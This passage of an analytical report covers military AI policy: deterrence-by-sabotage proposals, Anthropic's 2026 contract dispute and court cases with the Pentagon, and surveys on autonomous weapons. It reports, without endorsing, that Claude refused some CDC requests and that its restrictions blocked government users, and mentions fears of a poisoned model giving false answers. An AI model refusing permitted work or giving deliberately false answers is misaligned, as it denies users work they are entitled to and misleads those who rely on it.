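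Mazarr's proposal depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. If recursion works as Hendrycks expects, resilience might not be enough. Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system to protect them from attack, which would make it much harder for inspectors to count chips.

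### Did the nuclear vocabulary help?

Strategists took the deterrence proposal seriously. RAND analysts discussed targets, thresholds and incentives, and Hendrycks answered them point by point. This exchange was more useful than Robert Work's 2019 quarrel with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In September 2025, Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* collected papers by specialists in AI, international relations and national security. The argument also reached general readers through TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

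The vocabulary was probably only one of the reasons. Schmidt and Wang already had contacts in the Pentagon, which most campaigners lacked. Hendrycks and his co-authors also didn't ask the United States to give up a weapon, although their strategy would require the country to leave its AI projects open to attack.

Analysts paid attention to deterrence by sabotage, but by December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing was publicly known to have adopted it. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House instead emphasised protection, saying it would ensure that no entity could disable or degrade AI systems on which American troops depend without prior approval. This rule covers commercial suppliers as well as foreign saboteurs. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order issued the same month as signs of a more cautious approach to advanced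 AI, but caution at home is very different from mutual vulnerability. American controls on chip exports match the strategy's aim of limiting the spread of AI, but they began in 2022, before Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed the strategy.

The proposal for an international agency reached the UN Security Council in September 2026, when Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke there about the danger of losing control of AI. Altman asked for international standards, prompt reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders called for a slower pace, which is unlikely to have helped their case. The day before they spoke, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts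 to regulate AI.

By then, OpenAI was asking for a US-led coalition, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). In November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on an inclusive global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September resembles one of Altman's requests, but it has no inspectors and sets no limits on training.

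Moral appeals have so far done more than nuclear analogies to produce official texts. The campaign against autonomous weapons, which relied heavily on moral appeals, helped to produce the weakened draft that 128 countries accepted. Neither nuclear-inspired proposal has led to a negotiated text. The campaign also had much more time, since it began in 2013 and "Superintelligence Strategy" was less than two years old.

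## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

Unlike most technologists who have warned about military AI, Anthropic had something the Pentagon needed. By early 2026 the armed forces were using its AI model, Claude, on classified networks, and the company refused to allow two uses of it. Officials could not simply dismiss the company's warning, because it was written into a contract they wanted to change.

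### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, through the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. Much of the public information about this use comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

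Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than the public gets. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". These two limits were only written terms, because once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see what the military typed into it, change the model or switch it off.

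In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that the company might object. Amodei later told officials that Anthropic had no objection. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, in a memorandum with the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

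### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

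Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He said the company's leaders had "no idea what the real World is all about". Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban.

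Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Congress had created the label mainly to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems, and officials had typically used it against foreign adversaries. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

O'Brien reports that Amodei had complained that the two threats were "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, since an army can be in the bad position of needing a product from an unreliable supplier. It is harder to explain why Michael was still trying to sign a contract with a company he had just called "hostile" in a memorandum.

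### The Pentagon's case

Michael argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on how the armed forces use AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On this view, the company that makes an artillery shell does not choose where it lands, and voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the same argument to the appeals court. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war.

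The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On this view, the law already provided the protection Anthropic wanted, and a private list of forbidden uses would only add confusion because commanders would have to guess how the company interpreted it.

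Officials also worried about depending on Claude, which until early 2026 was the only AI model authorised for classified work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes a podcast in which Michael said the question about the Maduro raid had made him imagine the next operation. He feared a situation in which "some refusal happened" during the operation and left American troops at risk. He also feared that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it deliberately gave false answers.

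Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Calling would be too slow for missile defence, where the crew of a Phalanx gun may have only seconds to fire.

Anthropic seems to have conceded the missile example, since it agreed that December to let the Pentagon use its models for missile and cyber defence, according to Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026). Interceptors also rely on specialised software that is much faster than a language model. But Michael's broader point still holds, because nobody can list every emergency in a contract, and a phone call is a poor way to handle the ones left out.

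The argument about dependence is the strongest, because it holds even if everyone at Anthropic is honest. A model trained to refuse some requests will still refuse them on a military network that no one from the company can reach. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and the agency fixed the problem, but a military unit under fire could not wait for a fix like that.

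To reduce the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier, Michael sought others and soon had agreements with OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. "I need redundancy," he said. Having several suppliers would protect the Pentagon against refusals by any one of them, including a company that had signed the "all lawful uses" clause, and it does not require the government to label one of them a security risk.

### Reliability and principle

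Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude would make mistakes. WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) replays a CBS interview in which Amodei said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that engineers have not solved. In an email to Michael on 15 January, he said his proposals came from knowing "how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

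Technologists are best placed to say that AI models are not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though that claim could stop being true as the models improve. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei presented Anthropic as a willing supplier to the armed forces. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Directive 3000.09 already requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon. Parnell said the department did not want fully autonomous weapons anyway, so the two sides disagreed more about who would decide when Claude was ready for such use than about whether it was ready.

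On surveillance, Amodei's main concern was that AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that existing laws were written without this ability in mind. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. But a more reliable model would be better at assembling the data, so no test result could remove his main objection. Parnell's assurance did not satisfy him because "lawful" covers a great deal of surveillance if the law has not caught up.

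Amodei also questioned, as a matter of principle, the oversight of an army of drones that needed no soldiers to choose targets. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

An engineer has no special authority on such questions, but a seller does not need any to refuse a sale. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose has a veto only if the buyer cannot buy from another company. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. For a few months, though, the Pentagon had no approved alternative on its classified networks, so the accusation had some merit during that time.

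### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 review of computer supply chains | A 2018 law on supply chains across the government |
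| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The designation stands |

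Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found little support for the designation. It rested entirely on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating the contract. His memorandum described a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain back doors. The government later abandoned that claim, conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment.

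She also noted that the government kept working with Anthropic. In April 2026 the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

But the appeals court in Washington, applying the broader law, upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds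 Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

At the hearing in May, the judges used Anthropic's own warning against it. Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had been telling the Pentagon much the same thing for months. But every large language model is unpredictable in this way, so unpredictability justifies caution with all of them and does not explain why the Pentagon excluded one.

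The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under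 the 2018 law remains in force until the court decides.

### How security professionals split

Jack Shanahan, who had run Project Maven when Google's employees refused to help with it, wrote that people would reasonably expect him to side with the Pentagon. But he called Anthropic's two limits "reasonable" and said, "They're not trying to play cute here."

Shanahan agreed with both the warning and the company's right to give it. He thought no language model in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. "It's ludicrous even to suggest it," he wrote in the post that Marcus reprinted. In a longer extract in Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*, he added that Directive 3000.09 would not, "at least in theory", allow it without sufficient human oversight. He also warned that relying too much on such models at this stage was "a recipe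 for catastrophe".

His position has changed less since 2018 than it appears. Google's employees had objected to helping with drone strikes at all, whereas Anthropic was already helping the military and wanted to continue. An officer can believe in military AI and still agree with Anthropic.

Heather Roff, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, was the main author of the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI. She told WBUR that language models have limits in high-stakes operations. She also thought the new leadership had misread her work. The principle that AI should be "equitable" had become politically suspect, but she said it was about mathematical bias, such as a system that consistently errs in a direction nobody intended. Roff was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, because she had known Amodei for more than ten years and had written a paper with him on the misuse of AI.

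Most of the other insiders who sided with Anthropic wrote about the punishment. In March, 22 former senior military officials, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, asked the California court to block the designation (Newsday, 2026). Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Donald Arthur, a retired vice admiral, signed a letter calling the designation "a profound departure" from the law's purpose, according to Gizmodo. In April, a group of former national security officials argued in a brief to the appeals court, quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that the Pentagon could drop Anthropic if it preferred another product but could not punish the company for its beliefs.

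The brief that 17 former officials filed on 20 October followed the same pattern. The signatories had served under both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, reports their main arguments, which are largely about procurement:

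- The Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before it had produced any formal justification.
- It was retaliating against Anthropic for its public positions, as a warning to other contractors.
- The appeals court has exclusive authority over such designations, so its ruling will govern how the Pentagon treats every contractor.

The former officials wrote only a short passage about the two uses Anthropic had refused. They said the Pentagon had not explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, or how it could do so lawfully. They also said it had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the American commitment to use military AI in line with international law.

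These briefs show that many former officials feared an arbitrary defense secretary, a much more familiar danger than an unreliable language model. They are weaker evidence that the same people accepted Amodei's technical claim, because a retired admiral could sign any of them while believing that Claude should fly armed drones. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reproduces a docket with about fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic in April and one for the Pentagon. That count is also a poor guide to what military and security professionals thought, because serving officers could not easily join a brief and those who agreed with Hegseth already had the Justice Department to argue for them.

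Scott Rutter, a retired lieutenant colonel who led an infantry task force in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, criticised Anthropic on different grounds in the *Small Wars Journal* article. He called the company's virtue "selective" because Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, yet his company kept selling it as fast as possible. Anthropic was also willing to support a bombing campaign against Iran but not autonomous targeting, a distinction Rutter described as "risk management dressed as moral philosophy".

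Anthropic's inconsistency about jobs doesn't make it wrong about weapons, and Rutter called its concerns legitimate. The line he found incoherent is fairly common, since many officers support air strikes and still want a person to approve each one. He was more persuasive about who should set the rules. OpenAI signed an agreement within hours of Anthropic's refusal, so one company acting alone could not keep AI out of these uses. Rutter wanted an independent panel of technologists, commanders, lawyers and members of Congress to set binding standards, including a minimum of human control over lethal force. Such a panel would have answered Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives and much of Amodei's complaint about outdated law.

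Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in an open letter and in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation.

### Maven, Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The US armed forces reportedly still used it in the attack, since they had six months to replace it. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven.

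Roff described Maven as a way to gather satellite images, ship positions and intelligence reports and display them to the people who plan operations. GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026) reports that adding language models allowed the military to process five times as many targets a day. The article draws on the reporting of Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

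One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that average does not show how long anyone spent checking each one. Staff can work in parallel, and they may have prepared many of the targets before the war. If each target took one analyst 20 minutes to check, 14 analysts working around the clock could have checked all 1,000 in a day. But an analyst who spent 20 minutes with the information on the screen might still not notice that it was wrong.

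One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. All three could have contributed. An old database might have listed the building as military, software might have passed the entry along, and an officer might have trusted the result because the system was usually right. But these are different failures. Outdated intelligence can lead people to bomb a school even if they use no software, and better software does not help if a commander ignores a warning.

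The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each failure contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* from September. Palantir has an interest in saying so, as do officials in blaming the software, since blaming it takes attention away from the people who approved the strike.

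Claude's role is even less clear. Maven reportedly included Claude at the time, but no public evidence shows whether Claude handled any information about the school. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and that he said a human makes the final decision. It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks its models. For the same reason, the company could not have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting the two limits, even while they were in the contract.

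Neither limit applied to this kind of work. Anthropic had refused to let Claude choose and attack targets by itself, but it had accepted that Claude could help people choose them. Shanahan's warning about over-reliance addresses that use better than Anthropic's contract did. If a person approved the strike on Minab, as Amodei's account implies, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it, but a rule requiring someone to check how old the intelligence was before each attack might have.

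## What surveys of soldiers, researchers and the public show

The generals, engineers and executives who argue about military AI in public may not be typical of their professions. Surveys can help check whether technologists are generally cautious and soldiers confident. Most military samples are small, and researchers have rarely asked both groups the same question, but the surveys show that soldiers also have many doubts about autonomous weapons.

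### Troops and drone pilots

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, polled 1,000 American adults in May 2013, a month after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched. She told them that several nations were developing weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 55 per cent opposed the trend, 26 per cent favoured it and 18 per cent were unsure.

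Active-duty troops were more opposed to "killer robots" than other respondents were. The university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), reports opposition from 73 per cent of active-duty respondents, 63 per cent of veterans and 62 per cent of people with family in the military. It does not give the number of troops in the sample, but fewer than one American adult in a hundred is on active duty, so an ordinary sample of 1,000 would include only a handful. Even with 25 troops, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, nearly as large as the gap between the troops and the whole sample.

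People who favoured the weapons mostly hoped they would save American lives, but Carpenter noted that the active-duty respondents did not agree. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that relatives of serving troops were more likely to support the weapons than the troops themselves. If that holds beyond this small group, it somewhat weakens the argument that armies owe their soldiers these weapons.

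Drone pilots had more practical doubts. Defense One's *US Drone Pilots Are As Skeptical of Autonomy As Are Stephen Hawking* appeared in July 2015, just after AI researchers published their open letter. It drew on interviews with several pilots the month before. A captain at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, whom the military identified only as Kristi, wanted to be able to correct a fault herself rather than wonder what the code had done. She also wanted to give her full attention to any "strike that my name is on".

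Her commander, Colonel Jim Cluff, described a failed attempt to have one pilot fly four drones. It did not reduce the number of pilots needed, because someone still had to take over whenever a drone followed a target or fired. The plan had been for 150 pilots to do the work of 570, so pilots had a professional interest in doubting the plan. The military also chose which pilot to offer to reporters, and a few interviews cannot show what most pilots thought. Still, their reasons differed from those in the researchers' letter, which was mainly about an arms race.

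In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that the soldiers who direct air strikes preferred aircraft with a crew on board when ground forces were under fire. Some drone operators disputed this, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

### Did the words "killer robots" matter?

Carpenter also used her poll to test a complaint about the campaign's language. Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes, had accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics". In one question, half of the respondents read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". In a second question, half read the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and half read a plain description of a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

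The wording made almost no difference. Overall, 53 per cent supported the campaign and 19 per cent opposed it. Carpenter concluded in Duck of Minerva, an international affairs blog, that the idea of such weapons frightened people regardless of the name. Her test was fairly rough, because with about 500 people reading each version it could have missed a difference of five or six points, and because everyone had already read that no human would be in the loop.

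Carpenter's result is a good answer to McNeal, but it does not settle whether the name hurt the campaign in other ways. Critics such as Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek argue that science-fiction imagery made the subject easier to dismiss. Carpenter polled citizens, who had no policy to defend, whereas a diplomat who opposes a treaty can use a silly-sounding name as an excuse to avoid the subject, even if the name changes nobody's opinion of the weapons. When one of her readers raised the same worry, she replied that her test had found no harmful effect either, and that campaigners had told her the name was mainly meant to interest the media. Testing this properly would mean showing defence officials the same proposal under two names.

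Campaigners wanted public opinion on their side partly because an old clause in the law of war appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. In December 2018 the campaign commissioned an Ipsos poll in 26 countries, in which 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons and 22 per cent supported them, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

However, opinion can shift when a question mentions rivals. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 American poll in which 30 per cent supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were developing it. Michael Horowitz had found a similar effect in 2016, and he replied to Carpenter's criticism of that study in CNAS's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). A government that wants to build the weapons can reasonably claim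 that public opposition is conditional, but supporters were still a minority in the 2018 poll even when the question mentioned rivals.

### What machine-learning researchers would refuse to build

The best survey of technologists dates from September and October 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered. Each respondent considered two of three kinds of military work that other researchers might do. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics.

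Researchers therefore did not oppose every kind of military work, but they had little trust in the armed forces. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in its military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73, compared with 1.56 among the American public in a 2018 survey. Researchers trusted the United Nations far more than the public did and thought managing the risks of competition with China was much less important. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the China question may have lowered its score.

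These differences help explain why the Pentagon's appeals to patriotism and Chinese competition did little to calm the Google protest.

Thirty-one per cent of the respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. This probably overstates how many would follow through, since saying so in a survey is easier than threatening to resign, and threatening is easier than resigning. About a dozen people resigned from Google over Project Maven, though Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

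The survey's main weakness is that only 17 per cent of those contacted replied. It also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the large contracts that AI companies now have with the Pentagon, so opinions may have changed. The survey cannot show whether researchers are more cautious than soldiers. The share of researchers who strongly opposed colleagues' work on these weapons, 58 per cent, is close to the 65 per cent of Carpenter's active-duty respondents who strongly opposed the weapons themselves, but the questions differed and her military sample was tiny.

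Knowing about AI does not seem to make people more supportive of using it in weapons. Horowitz and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People familiar with AI were more likely to support its use in cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not in weapons. Few respondents had used a weapon with AI, so the results reflect general attitudes more than experience.

### Officers at the war colleges

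Paul Lushenko, an army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, has done some of the most detailed work with serving officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2023 at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, such as the technology's accuracy, the number of civilians killed and the degree of human control. The officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

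Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems, 0.68 for those that shared control with a person, and 0.70 for the most accurate systems. Civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it to 0.47 in the scenarios with the highest toll. One officer would accept civilian casualties only if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. Officers also trusted AI more when international or American rules governed it.

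Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but most of these averages are above neutral. On his evidence, they were willing to trust AI under conditions that many AI researchers would recognise, such as accuracy and human supervision. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no measurable difference to their trust, which makes sense because a rival's adoption of the technology does not make it more reliable.

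A rival's decision might still persuade an officer to use a machine without trusting it. A second experiment at the two colleges that month, reported in Lushenko's *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), gives some support to this. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to five groups that read about different uses of AI. The officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace forms of war that go against their own preferences, because senior leaders have planned around them.

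These officers were volunteers from two colleges, not a representative sample of the armed forces. If the second sample was about as large as the first, each of its five groups had only about 20 people. Both experiments measured opinions about imaginary weapons, without the fatigue and fear of a real crisis.

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the first experiment to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The students trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept mistakes about targets if the technology helped the mission. The difference could reflect their age or their lack of experience in war, but the comparison cannot separate the two.

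### Trusting a machine too much or too little

In practice, officers may trust a machine's advice more or less than they say they do. Psychologists call trusting a machine too much automation bias, which includes both following its wrong advice and failing to act because it gave no warning. A Patriot crew that accepts a false missile warning shows this bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they disregarded correct data about an airliner.

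In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested both in cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was wrong half the time, and the cadets could change their answer. The comparison group was made up of people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken part in an earlier run of the same experiment in nine countries.

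| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Date | May 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The percentages in these rows are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

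The study treats the last row as showing equal algorithm aversion, but that figure is hard to accept. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in roughly 258 of them. The study counts 229 cases of aversion. For all of these to be refusals of correct advice, cadets would have had to misidentify the aircraft at first in nearly nine in ten of those 258 rounds, although they had identified 77 per cent correctly during practice. The count probably includes many cases in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

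The result on automation bias is more convincing, and the cadets' other answers fit it. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers than the public, so a single scale from cautious to confident can't capture their views. They were also much less inclined than the public to think AI more accurate than people.

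Training may explain the cadets' performance, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment did not test the effect of training. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so the cadets had more chance to see an AI make mistakes than the people surveyed earlier. They were also volunteers, and one of the researchers works at West Point.

The result is hard to apply to war mainly because the experiment's AI was wrong so often. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a targeting system get 200 entries right has more reason to stop checking than a cadet whose AI adviser keeps making visible mistakes.

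An army's procedures can also produce over-reliance on AI that no test of individuals would detect. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli staff had only seconds to check targets from the Lavender system were probably incorrect. They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training staff to be more sceptical would not have been enough unless commanders also changed the levels they accepted.

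### Why people who fear AI may want armies to have it

The largest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), polled 9,000 members of the public in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain.

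People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Each extra point on the scale of perceived risk was associated with about 0.1 points more support for military AI, after the researchers controlled for other attitudes. By comparison, each extra point on the scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support. The link between perceived risk and support also appeared when the researchers looked at the fully autonomous system alone.

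Jungherr and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People who think AI is dangerous may expect other countries to build it anyway, and conclude that their own army would be vulnerable without it. A high risk score may also partly reflect a belief that AI is important, since people can think a technology is both promising and dangerous.

A simpler explanation may lie in the risk questions, which covered unemployment, manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity, but not weapons that hit the wrong target. Someone could worry about losing a job to AI and still want it to shoot down missiles. Some people also tend to rate any statement in a questionnaire highly, which would make unrelated answers rise together. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, confidence in the international order also went with more support for military AI, by the same amount as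 worry about AI did.

Respondents took the survey only once, so it cannot show which explanation is right, or whether hearing a warning about AI changes anyone's mind about military AI. If the first explanation is correct, a technologist who convinces people that AI is dangerous may also convince some of them that their own country needs it first. The Pentagon's John Sherman reasoned similarly when he rejected a pause in 2023.
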